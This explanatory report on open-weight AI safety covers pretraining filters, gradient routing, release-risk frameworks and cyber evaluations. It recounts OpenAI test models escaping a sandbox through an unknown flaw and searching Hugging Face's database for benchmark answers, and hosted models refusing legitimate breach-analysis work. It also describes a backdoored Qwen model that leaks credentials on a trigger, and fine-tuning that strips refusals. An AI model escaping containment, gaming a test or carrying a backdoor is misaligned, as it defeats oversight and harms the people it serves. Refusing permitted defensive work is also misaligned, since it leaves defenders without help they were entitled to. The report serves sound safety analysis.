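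Tencent's definition of "defensive" is narrow, because defenders do much of the work it excludes. Analysts reverse-engineer malicious software to learn what it does, and companies hire penetration testers. Tencent's specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed higher risks in helping users break into software, but the news reports include no scores and no comparison with a version trained without the restriction. Tencent planned to publish the weights later, along with a report on its safety testing that could include both.

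Alibaba did not release the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model, so users cannot download or customise the full version. Ding and Anderson do not say how the company reduced the model's offensive abilities. Withholding the weights is a stronger measure than filtering, because Alibaba keeps control of the model. Z.AI took another route with GLM-5.3 in August, carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights.

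Open-weight models that can hack are a more immediate worry than open-weight models with dangerous knowledge of biology. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese security firm Fangcun AI, considers removing material on offensive hacking from training a good balance between cost and effect, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026).

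American companies with hosted models can instead choose their users. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted security researchers access to GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. A company that publishes its weights has to make one choice for everybody. This explains the interest in a third option, teaching the model the dual-use subject but confining that knowledge to one part of the network, so the developer can remove that part before release.

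### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, each example can shift every weight in the network, by an amount that depends on the weight's gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would alter the penalty for a wrong prediction. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024), blocks some of these shifts depending on the text. In simplified form, the rule for weight i and example x is

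wᵢ ← wᵢ − η · mᵢ(x) · gᵢ(x)

where gᵢ(x) is the gradient, η sets the size of the step and mᵢ(x) is a mask. Ordinary training amounts to setting every mask to 1. With gradient routing, the developer sets aside some weights for the dual-use subject. When the text is about that subject, the mask is 1 for those weights and 0 for the others, so only the reserved part learns from it. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero and publishes what is left.

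Cloud and colleagues tried this with virology in a model of 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 tokens related to the subject and, whenever one came up, directed the learning to 80 reserved units in each of the network's first eight layers. They then deleted those units and repaired some of the general damage with 32 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary educational text. Finally, they retrained the model on two of the hazardous papers behind the WMDP test, as an attacker might.

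The average penalty per token ended up 0.182 higher than before on the hazardous papers and 0.032 higher on ordinary text, which corresponds to increases in perplexity of about 20% and 3%. This separation took very few labels, but it is modest. A model that predicts virology papers 20% less well may still know plenty of virology, and an attack with only two examples is a weak attack.

### When the labels are wrong

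Every classifier mislabels some text, and the errors affect filtering and routing differently. Suppose a classifier catches 950 of 1,000 dangerous documents. With filtering, the model never sees those 950, but the whole network learns from the other 50. With routing, the reserved part of the network trains on the 950 and learns to predict such text. When the model trains on one of the 50 missed documents, the reserved part already predicts much of it, so the rest of the network learns less from it.

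The missed documents then do limited damage because, as in refusal training, tokens that the model already expects change its weights very little. The rest of the network therefore has less to learn from these documents, and the reserved units that are already active learn some of what remains. Cloud and colleagues found that routing separated abilities even when they had labelled only a limited and fairly arbitrary part of the relevant data.

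| Kind of text | Filtering | Reserved part, removed before release |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and caught | The model never learns from it | Mostly the reserved part learns from it |
| Dangerous but missed | The whole network learns from it | The reserved part takes up some of it |
| Harmless but flagged | The model never learns from it | Mostly the reserved part learns from it, and removal deletes this |

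The last row shows that false alarms still do damage, but the model loses nothing until the developer removes the part. One training run produces both a full model, which the developer could host for vetted users, and a reduced one, which it could publish. Moonshot, by contrast, had to train two versions to get its comparison.

### Anthropic's knowledge localisation

Shilov and colleagues at Anthropic developed the idea further in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), where their main concern was label errors. Cloud and colleagues had masked the gradients of the network's internal activity, which still lets the target text alter some weights outside the reserved part. Shilov's method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), instead masks the gradients of the weights, so text labelled as belonging to the target subject updates only the reserved weights.

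The team tested it on two stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. In one test, they trained a model on synthetic text in two languages and removed one language. In the other, they trained a model on English Wikipedia and removed biology. For each method, they measured how well the model predicted text about biology, subjects close to biology, and everything else. A good method makes the model much worse at predicting biology and barely changes how well it predicts everything else.

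When some labels were wrong, SGTM gave a better trade-off than either filtering or the original gradient routing. On Wikipedia, the original method separated biology from the rest about as well as a weak filter did, but it wasted so much computing that this alone would rule it out for a frontier developer. Its fully trained model predicted both kinds of text only about as well as the weakly filtered model did after 20% of its training.

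An attacker needed seven times as many fine-tuning steps to restore knowledge removed with SGTM as knowledge removed with RMU, the standard unlearning method. RMU is a weak baseline, though, because fine-tuning undoes it easily. Like a filtered model, a model with its reserved part removed should still be vulnerable to a user who pastes the missing documents into the prompt.

These models were tiny by current standards. Wikipedia is also easier to label than the web, since its articles mostly stick to one subject, while a forum thread may move from fixing a router to breaking into one. The language test is easier still, because an English story contains almost no Spanish, whereas programming and hacking share most of their content.

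### Modular training

AE Studio, an American software and AI research company, worked with Anthropic on a related approach in 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned the work in a July statement on open-weight models, listing "modular training strategies" among the promising ways to make such models safer. The statement does not explain how the modules learn separate subjects, what a model loses when the developer removes one, or how the method handles wrong labels. It is therefore a sign of a leading developer's interest, not evidence that modules work better than filtering. Amodei also argued that testing should establish whether the risks of open models can be reduced.

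Many large models already consist of separate parts, but they are not modular in the sense needed here. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of its components, so about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time. Nothing in ordinary training makes these components divide up subjects by how dangerous they are, so deleting one would probably remove small parts of many abilities and leave most of the hacking skill in place. Any modular method has to impose that division during training, which again requires labels.

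### Could a developer remove hacking this way?

Neither Cloud's team nor Shilov's tried to remove hacking skill. Tolerance for label errors would help with cases such as a stray exploit guide in a large collection of code, but not with text that has no correct label, such as the patch for the mail server. A model trained on that patch learns both to repair a missing length check and to recognise one in other people's software.

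A developer would have to decide what to put in the reserved part of the model. Putting patches and debugging exercises there would remove much of the coding ability that people download the published model for. The model would keep its general skills if only exploit techniques went there, and Moonshot credits those skills with most of K3.1 Pro's 81.0% score. Removing only exploit techniques would still make sense if the hardest exploits depend on specialised techniques, as Hacktron's experience suggests. A developer could check by training a coding model with a reserved part for exploit techniques, then comparing its performance with and without that part on tasks as hard as the PHP one.

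## What filtering costs open developers and their users

Only the team that pretrains a model can choose its pretraining data. Many teams that publish open-weight models fine-tune a model that another developer trained and publish the result. According to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute think tank, Hugging Face hosts 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, and some of the largest American open releases of 2026 started from Chinese models.

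Teams that build products on an open-weight model inherit what the original developer's data taught it, including any misleading political claims or knowledge of virology. The Manhattan Institute cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, even when the testers ran downloaded weights and wrote in English.

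A team adapting an open-weight model can try unlearning or circuit breaking, but a little fine-tuning undoes both. Unlearning lasts longer if the team then damages the model with noise and repairs it by distillation, but in experiments with languages and arithmetic, the strongest version of this method took 60–80% as much computing as retraining. The team can also choose a base model whose developer says it filtered the training data, though the team usually can't check that claim.

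A team that adapts a filtered model can also undo the filtering by accident. A hospital might fine-tune the model on papers about infectious disease, restore some of the removed knowledge, and publish the result without considering its possible use in weapons.

### What a mistake costs

A developer that finds a gap in its pretraining filter after the run has ended may have to repeat the run, which can take most of a small laboratory's computing capacity for weeks. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that pretraining the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, a model family from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, took about 1.05 million chip-hours. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute had 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips for the project, so repeating that stage would occupy all of them for about six weeks. At an assumed price of $2 to $4 per chip-hour, it would cost about $2 million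 to $4 million.

Larger models take more computing to train. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the main training run of a 70-billion-parameter model at a Swiss supercomputing centre took about 6 million chip-hours. A company with 100,000 chips like Olmo's could in theory repeat Olmo's pretraining in half a day. The company's own flagship model would need far more computing than Olmo did, but the company could spare the chips for a second attempt more easily than a smaller developer could.

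The cost also depends on the training stage at which the mistake happened. After pretraining, Olmo 3's developers did midtraining on a smaller set of selected text, and then post-training. The table uses their figures for the 32-billion-parameter model.

| Where the mistake is | What the developer repeats | Approximate chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Pretraining and every later stage | 1,050,000, plus the later stages |
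| Midtraining data | Midtraining and every later stage | At most 37,000, plus the later stages |
| Post-training | Part of post-training | 113,000 for one long reinforcement-learning run |

The last figure comes from a 21-day run on 224 chips that produced Olmo 3.1, an improved version of the model. Repairing a refusal should take much less compute, since Qi and colleagues extended refusals further into a model's replies with only 256 examples. The middle row helps explain why a company might filter only the later stages, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Correcting a mistake at those stages takes much less compute, but anything the model learned in pretraining remains.

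Filtering out too much text is easier to fix than filtering out too little. If a developer removes useful biology, it can train the finished model on the missing text, and the relearning experiments suggest this would take a tiny fraction of the original computing. If dangerous text gets through, the developer must rely on weaker methods or train a new model from scratch. This is a good reason to filter strictly at first, although nobody has shown that a model trained on the missing text later learns everything it would have learned from it originally.

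If a released model refuses too much, users can strip out the refusals with a free tool, but to add knowledge they need and the model lacks, they have to collect the text, rent chips and know how to train a model.

A trial can catch some errors before the main run. Training two models the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, would take about 31,000 chip-hours. That is 3% of Olmo's pretraining run and less than half a percent of the 6.85 million chip-hours used to develop the Olmo 3 family. But small models know little about specialist subjects even without a filter, so a trial may miss gaps that would matter in a larger model.

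### Who loses useful knowledge

The WMDP biosecurity test gives an idea of what a strict biology filter removes. One question is about the mutations that appeared when H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. Someone planning an attack might want the answer, but so would a public health team deciding whether a new strain is dangerous. Another is about the difficulty of building a genetic system for large viruses such as the one that causes COVID-19, which also matters to vaccine researchers.

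O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little, and they warn that this may affect a model in ways that standard tests miss. The general tests they used cover schoolwork, common sense and reading, so a model could become worse at advising an infectious-disease doctor with little change in its scores. Nobody appears to have measured that loss. Rathi and Radford's experiment, which removed nearly all medical text, shows how large the loss could be, but no developer would filter that much. In the study of protein models, which is closer to real practice, an HIV researcher would have lost far more than a flu researcher.

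Some of these users can make up the loss by putting documents in the prompt, which a filtered model can still read. A virology laboratory, for example, has the papers. This ability makes filtering a weaker safeguard, but it also means that experts lose less. It is less help to a nurse using a small model on a laptop without an internet connection, who may not know which paper to look for. Yet working offline is one of the main reasons to choose an open-weight model.

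When developers release only filtered models, safety researchers lose access to models that still have the dangerous knowledge, which they need to test new unlearning methods and to measure what a filter does. EleutherAI published both filtered and unfiltered models and judged the risk low, partly because its models were weaker than other open models of the same size. A frontier developer couldn't rely on that argument. Comparing filtered and unfiltered versions of a frontier model would answer the most important open questions about filtering, but the unfiltered version would also be the most dangerous model to publish.

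### The Hugging Face investigation

Security workers faced a related problem in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking skills on ExploitGym with their refusals weakened and its usual misuse filters switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software meant to limit their internet access, got online and looked for the test's answers in Hugging Face's database. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model.

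The investigators wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that they first tried leading hosted models. The analysis required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

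The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, and ran it on its own machines. In hours, the agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys, which the team would normally have expected to take days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and vet such a model before an emergency. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. One commenter on the disclosure asked whether organisations with little hardware could do the same, and another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four small desktop AI computers.

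This case is strong evidence that defenders benefit from a capable model they control. It is weaker evidence about filtering, because the hosted models had the necessary knowledge and the obstacle was the safeguards around them. A filtered open-weight model would probably have accepted the work, since Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of Artificial Analysis's cybersecurity questions on safety grounds. Filtering also barely hinders reading text in the prompt, which made up much of the investigation.

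A filter could still have made the analysis worse. An investigator may have to reverse-engineer malicious code to understand it, and Tencent kept reverse engineering out of Hy4's training. No one knows how much worse a filtered model would be at this work, because no one has run the same investigation with filtered and unfiltered versions of a model. A developer could do so with logs from past attacks, which would show more about how filtering affects defenders than a test of writing exploits does.

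### Two versions, or vetted access

A developer could train both a filtered and an unfiltered model, publish the filtered one and keep the other for trusted users. For a laboratory the size of Olmo's, a second pretraining run would occupy the whole cluster for another six weeks. If the developer filters only the later stages of training, a second version takes much less compute. Gradient routing could in principle produce both models from one run, but researchers have tried it only on small models.

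The developer then has to look after the unfiltered version. It can host the model, which means checking users' identities and monitoring what they do, and a small laboratory may have no staff for either. It can instead send the weights to approved researchers, which suits those who need to study the network's internal activity, but a single leaked copy would permanently defeat the purpose of the filter.

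*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, in which a rigorous risk assessment determines the degree of openness. Publishing the filtered weights and restricting the unfiltered ones would fit this scheme.

OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which, according to The Record, lets the company use OpenAI's leading models without the restrictive safety filters. But OpenAI announced this eight days after the attack on the company ended, when Hugging Face had already begun its own analysis with GLM-5.2. Approving defenders in advance would solve the timing problem, but they would still have to send the attacker's data and stolen credentials outside their own systems. Hugging Face counted avoiding this as a benefit of running the model itself.

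Vetting also favours organisations that a provider can easily recognise. A well-known company with a security team is simple to approve, while an independent researcher, or a hospital in a country where the provider has no staff, may wait longer or get no access. Publishing a filtered model gives all of them the same access, but they all get a model with gaps in its knowledge.

### Publishing the training data

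A filter is easiest to check when its developer publishes the training data. Outsiders can then search for dangerous documents it missed, count the harmless ones it removed and see whether it treated some subjects or groups unfairly. But Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* notes that open-weight models usually come without their training data or training code.

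Publication also helps people who want the removed material. If the original collection is public, anyone can compare it with the filtered version to find what was removed. Publishing the filter has the same effect, because anyone can run it on the original collection and keep what it rejects.

How much the flagged documents would help an attacker depends on the filter's precision. O'Brien and colleagues' term list flagged about a twelfth of the web documents in their collection. Someone searching the flagged documents would therefore find a hazardous one about twelve times as often as someone searching the whole collection, but would still have to read about nine documents to find one. A more precise filter keeps more harmless text in the training data, but the documents it flags are more useful to an attacker, so the developer has more reason to keep them private.

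O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they removed for *Deep Ignorance*, but this gives limited protection because they drew most of their text from DCLM, a public collection of web pages that still contains those documents. Withholding the list does slow an attacker down, which matters if, as the researchers argue, assembling good data is the hardest part of retraining a filtered model.

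A developer can let others judge its filter without sharing all of its data. It can publish its definition of what to remove, the share of documents removed, the filter's estimated error rates, and test scores for a matching model trained without the filter. It can also let an independent auditor read samples of the removed documents in confidence. The auditor would still have to trust that the developer used the filter it described.

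A summary of the training data is much less informative than the data itself. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, notes that open-source developers covered by the EU's AI Act must still publish a summary of the content they trained on. A list of the main sources could satisfy someone concerned about copyright without showing whether a virology filter worked.

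### Duties that pass to whoever runs the model

An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines takes on work that a hosting company would otherwise do. Cooley lists access controls, monitoring, safeguards against inappropriate content, and compliance with privacy and breach-notification rules. The organisation may also have to bear the full cost of a harmful or infringing answer. Many providers of hosted models promise to cover some of those losses, but the publisher of a free download may not.

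Many companies are about to take on these duties. In a Capgemini survey cited by Cybernews, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year, partly to save money. The neobank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% by moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models.

On October 16, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduced guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA for companies that deploy open-weight models. The guidance sorts the risks into five categories and 30 more specific types. Help Net Security reports that its first piece of advice is to "establish provenance before behavior". This means using a cryptographic signature to confirm that a model file is the one the developer published, and recording an unsigned file as an open risk.

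Behavioural tests can't replace that check. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in a Qwen model, which then leaked a project's credentials whenever its input contained a trigger. An ordinary test without the trigger would have missed the backdoor. Filtering out training data about biology or hacking would not stop this kind of attack either, because the harmful examples need not mention those subjects.

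The signature check matters especially for filtered models, because someone may have trained the missing knowledge back in and uploaded the result under a similar name. A company that tests only ordinary office tasks would not notice. A valid signature shows that the file is the developer's own, but not that the developer's filter worked.

Microsoft and NVIDIA also warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its task performance. Filtering withstands harmless fine-tuning better than refusal training does, but a company can reintroduce the filtered knowledge by connecting its model to a search tool or document library. It then has to control which documents the model can reach and who can ask about them.

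Retraining and redistributing weights can lag behind new threats, so Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend controls that a company can update quickly, such as input and output filters, request limits and human oversight. They also advise watching for newly discovered flaws and for changes to the sites that distribute the model. A company without the staff for this can rent the same open-weight model from a hosting firm. Cooley notes that such firms may offer security controls and contractual protection, but the customer then has to assess how the host handles the customer's data.

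Testing is getting easier. On December 1, 2026, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a free set of tools it built with Microsoft and other companies to measure a model's risks and the effect of reducing them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, Artificial Analysis has added NVIDIA and Microsoft's list of risks to its safety index, which tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests so that users can see whether stronger safeguards have made a model less useful. This comparison can catch excessive refusals, but to catch excessive filtering it would also need questions from the specialists who lose most from filtering, and experts to check the answers.

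## How developers decide whether to publish weights

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so a careful developer tests the model first. It measures what the model can do with its safeguards switched off, then simulates misuse, for example by fine-tuning the model for harm or having it attack a mock corporate network. It compares the results with what people can already get elsewhere, then decides whether to publish the weights, delay their release, weaken the model or keep the weights private.

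OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing and published it in August. Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's later training, and Alibaba did not publish the weights of its newest flagship model. Developers have no shared standard for choosing among these options. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel points out that the decision rests solely on the developer's own judgement.

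### Marginal risk

Developers that explain a release often rely on the comparison with what is already available. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define marginal risk as the extra risk of deliberate misuse that open-weight models create beyond hosted models or older technology such as web search. For one kind of misuse, it can be written as

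marginal risk = R(with the release) − R(baseline)

where R is the expected harm and the baseline is whatever the assessor compares the release with.

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating how much risk open models add. The assessor names the threat and the people likely to carry it out, then describes the existing risk and the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence of added risk from open models, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. The dangers described in those six studies could still be real, but the studies alone did not show that open models had increased them.

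The researchers analysed two kinds of misuse themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for tools that search software for security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image generators had made these much easier for non-experts to produce, people had already used them this way, and many of the generators could run on a phone or laptop.

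Kapoor and colleagues reached their conclusion about security flaws in February 2024. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and they expected the risk to change as models improved. Hackers have since used an open-weight DeepSeek model in real attacks.

A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline. Suppose that an attacker succeeds 1.0% of the time with a search engine, 1.5% with a hosted model, 1.9% with the best existing open-weight model and 2.0% with a new one. The new model's marginal risk is 1.0 percentage point against the search engine, 0.5 against the hosted model and 0.1 against the existing open-weight model. A developer could accurately report any of these figures. Kapoor and colleagues warn against treating hosted models as a safe baseline, since attackers can get past their safeguards too.

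### When each release becomes the next baseline

Comparing each new model with the best existing open-weight model has a serious weakness. Once a developer publishes a model, that model becomes part of what is already available, and the next developer can go slightly further. If each release may add up to d to the risk, then after n releases

Rₙ ≤ R₀ + n·d

where R₀ is the risk at the start. With d at 0.1 percentage points, ten releases could raise the attacker's success rate from 1.9% to 2.9%, and every one of them would pass the test.

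Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI warned in their study of gpt-oss that a series of releases could make open models dangerous without any single release making a clear jump. They wrote that developers should therefore consider absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds.

A released model also raises the baseline of what is already available, whether or not its developer tested it. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. A developer that tested its next model could then include those two in the baseline.

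Marginal risk is only part of a release decision. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework for assessing it does not weigh the risk against the benefits of publishing or the drawbacks of withholding the weights, and that it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it, using a method that Wallace and colleagues called malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

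OpenAI's researchers first removed gpt-oss's refusals, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model's scores on general tests held up. The researchers then trained it in biology and hacking. In biology, they taught it to browse the web while reasoning and to find errors they had used OpenAI's o3 to insert into laboratory protocols. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a program or website to retrieve a hidden string, and blocked websites that contained solutions.

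The team mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. A model reaches that level in biology when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology comparison, the team used a version of o3 without refusals. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table gives the biology results for the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss.

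| Test | Against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
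| Four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About equal | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |

Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. An attacker with far less than a million dollars could do both, so the scenario's large budget probably mattered less than it seems.

Training gpt-oss for hacking had little effect. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and the browser helped in only 4% of cases. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge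 to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably be noticed.

OpenAI published gpt-oss partly because it concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing what was available. Its comparison may have overstated gpt-oss's lead over rival models, because the team did not fine-tune those models for harm. But most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, some results had wide margins of error, and the team had not trained gpt-oss on the documents filtered out of its original training data.

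Özcan and colleagues call this approach sensible on the surface but object that OpenAI measured itself against a changing baseline, used its own framework and had no outside oversight. SecureBio's tests were a partial check on the measurements, but OpenAI alone decided how to interpret them.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek has made comparison with other models a written rule. On December 3, 2026, it published a summary of its policy on systemic risk, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. The company assigns a model one of three levels in each area. The Chinese technology site ITHome lists the conditions.

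| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, explicit approval and a test without guardrails; the company also considers a staged release |
| L3 | Equal to or above the global frontier | No publication unless red-line analysis shows a sufficient safety margin, which DeepSeek documents internally |

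A red line is a limit beyond which the company considers a risk unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between that limit and the risk that remains after safeguards, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). Comparing models by area matters because a model can trail the leaders in overall rankings and still be unusually good at one dangerous task.

According to Exame, DeepSeek also plans to turn off its online service's protections when it tests models whose weights it may publish. It will approve the hosted service and the weights separately, so customers may be able to use a model on DeepSeek's website but not download it. If the company can't show a safety margin, it can delay the release, substitute another version or limit particular abilities, according to Inc. Russia.

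An ethics committee of at least seven people, who may include outside experts, oversees DeepSeek's AI risk management policy, which the company will review at least once a year, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*.

The policy is a change of direction. In July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company would open even its strongest models, according to accounts quoted in AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*. The new document does not close any particular model, and DeepSeek still defends open weights as good for research and competition. DeepSeek could lose customers if it keeps a model private. Inc. Russia notes that companies with confidential data can turn to open-weight models from Alibaba, Moonshot and others.

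The red-line analysis partly answers the problem of the moving baseline, because it assesses how much risk remains rather than how much the model adds. But models at L1 don't need this analysis, however capable they are, and L1 covers more models each time a rival publishes something stronger. If hosted models improve quickly, the boundary between L2 and L3 also rises, and a model that would once have been at L3 falls to L2.

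DeepSeek's red lines are hard to check. The company says they rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, according to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. Since DeepSeek documents the safety margin internally, outsiders can't tell whether a "sufficient" margin means the same thing for each model.

### What other developers publish

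Many of DeepSeek's competitors already had frontier safety policies, in which a developer describes how it will keep the risks of its most capable models acceptable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve, including those of Meta, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI, but none from a Chinese developer.

A company with a general safety policy may still not test an open-weight model as an attacker would use it. Wallace and colleagues note that when Google and Meta released Gemma and Llama 3, they estimated possible harm by reporting how often the models refused unsafe prompts. This test measures only the released version, before anyone removes the refusals.

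Chinese developers have published even fewer safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It found safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine had results at or before launch, in time to inform a decision to download the model. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control.

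These figures measure disclosure, and companies may test more than they publish. A person familiar with the matter said in 2025 that DeepSeek had evaluated frontier risks internally, according to the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*. The SemiAnalysis count also goes back to 2021, when models were far weaker, and the firm gave no comparable figure for American developers.

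Some companies outside China, and some that do not publish weights, also have poor safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, France's Mistral and America's xAI, while Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. The institute published the grades in July, before DeepSeek's new policy.

### How Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 measured up

Government institutes have begun testing open-weight models themselves. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported on the model's hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Launching a hosted version first lets outsiders test a model while its developer can still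 hold back the weights.

The institutes used ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. They also used The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. They switched off the outer safeguards of the American hosted models to measure the models' full ability. The table combines the institutes' results with the more exact percentages that The Decoder reported.

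| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, on average |
| Average progress through the network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of ten runs, while the two best hosted models did so in six and seven. With so few runs, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it does not show whether K3 could attack a well-defended network.

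K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. GLM-5.2, Z.AI's open-weight model from June, complied just as readily, refusing none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the safety non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI judged its ability on such tasks to be a few months behind that of two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A determined attacker could remove refusals from an open-weight model anyway, but releasing it without them saves casual users the small effort of doing so.

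On these results, both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 would have been at L2 for hacking under DeepSeek's scheme when they came out. Each was the strongest open-weight model in the tests but trailed the best hosted ones. The boundaries between levels can move quickly. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, close to the average for leading American models in July. A new model with that ability would have been just short of L3 in July. Now that K3.1 Pro's weights are public, a slightly weaker model could qualify for L1 on this test and need no red-line analysis for hacking. The comparison is approximate because Moonshot ran its own test.

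K3.1 Pro's score is more than twice what the institutes measured for Kimi K3, so the model added a lot to what people could download. Moonshot instead compared K3.1 Pro with hosted models that had been public for at least three months, and by that measure it added little.

### How far open models trail

Estimates of the gap between open-weight and hosted models depend on what researchers measure. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 with the earliest hosted models that performed about as well. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short hacking tasks and just under seven months behind on longer simulated attacks, though the second estimate is based on fewer tests. Most open-weight models that AISI tested in 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind.

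The research group Epoch AI estimated on October 16 that open models trailed closed ones by 6 to 7 months in hacking, in a study listed in its *Open-weight models*. It had found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones, but 8 to 10 months on ones with private questions. One likely reason is that public questions can end up in training data and inflate a model's scores.

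| Estimate | What it measures | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |
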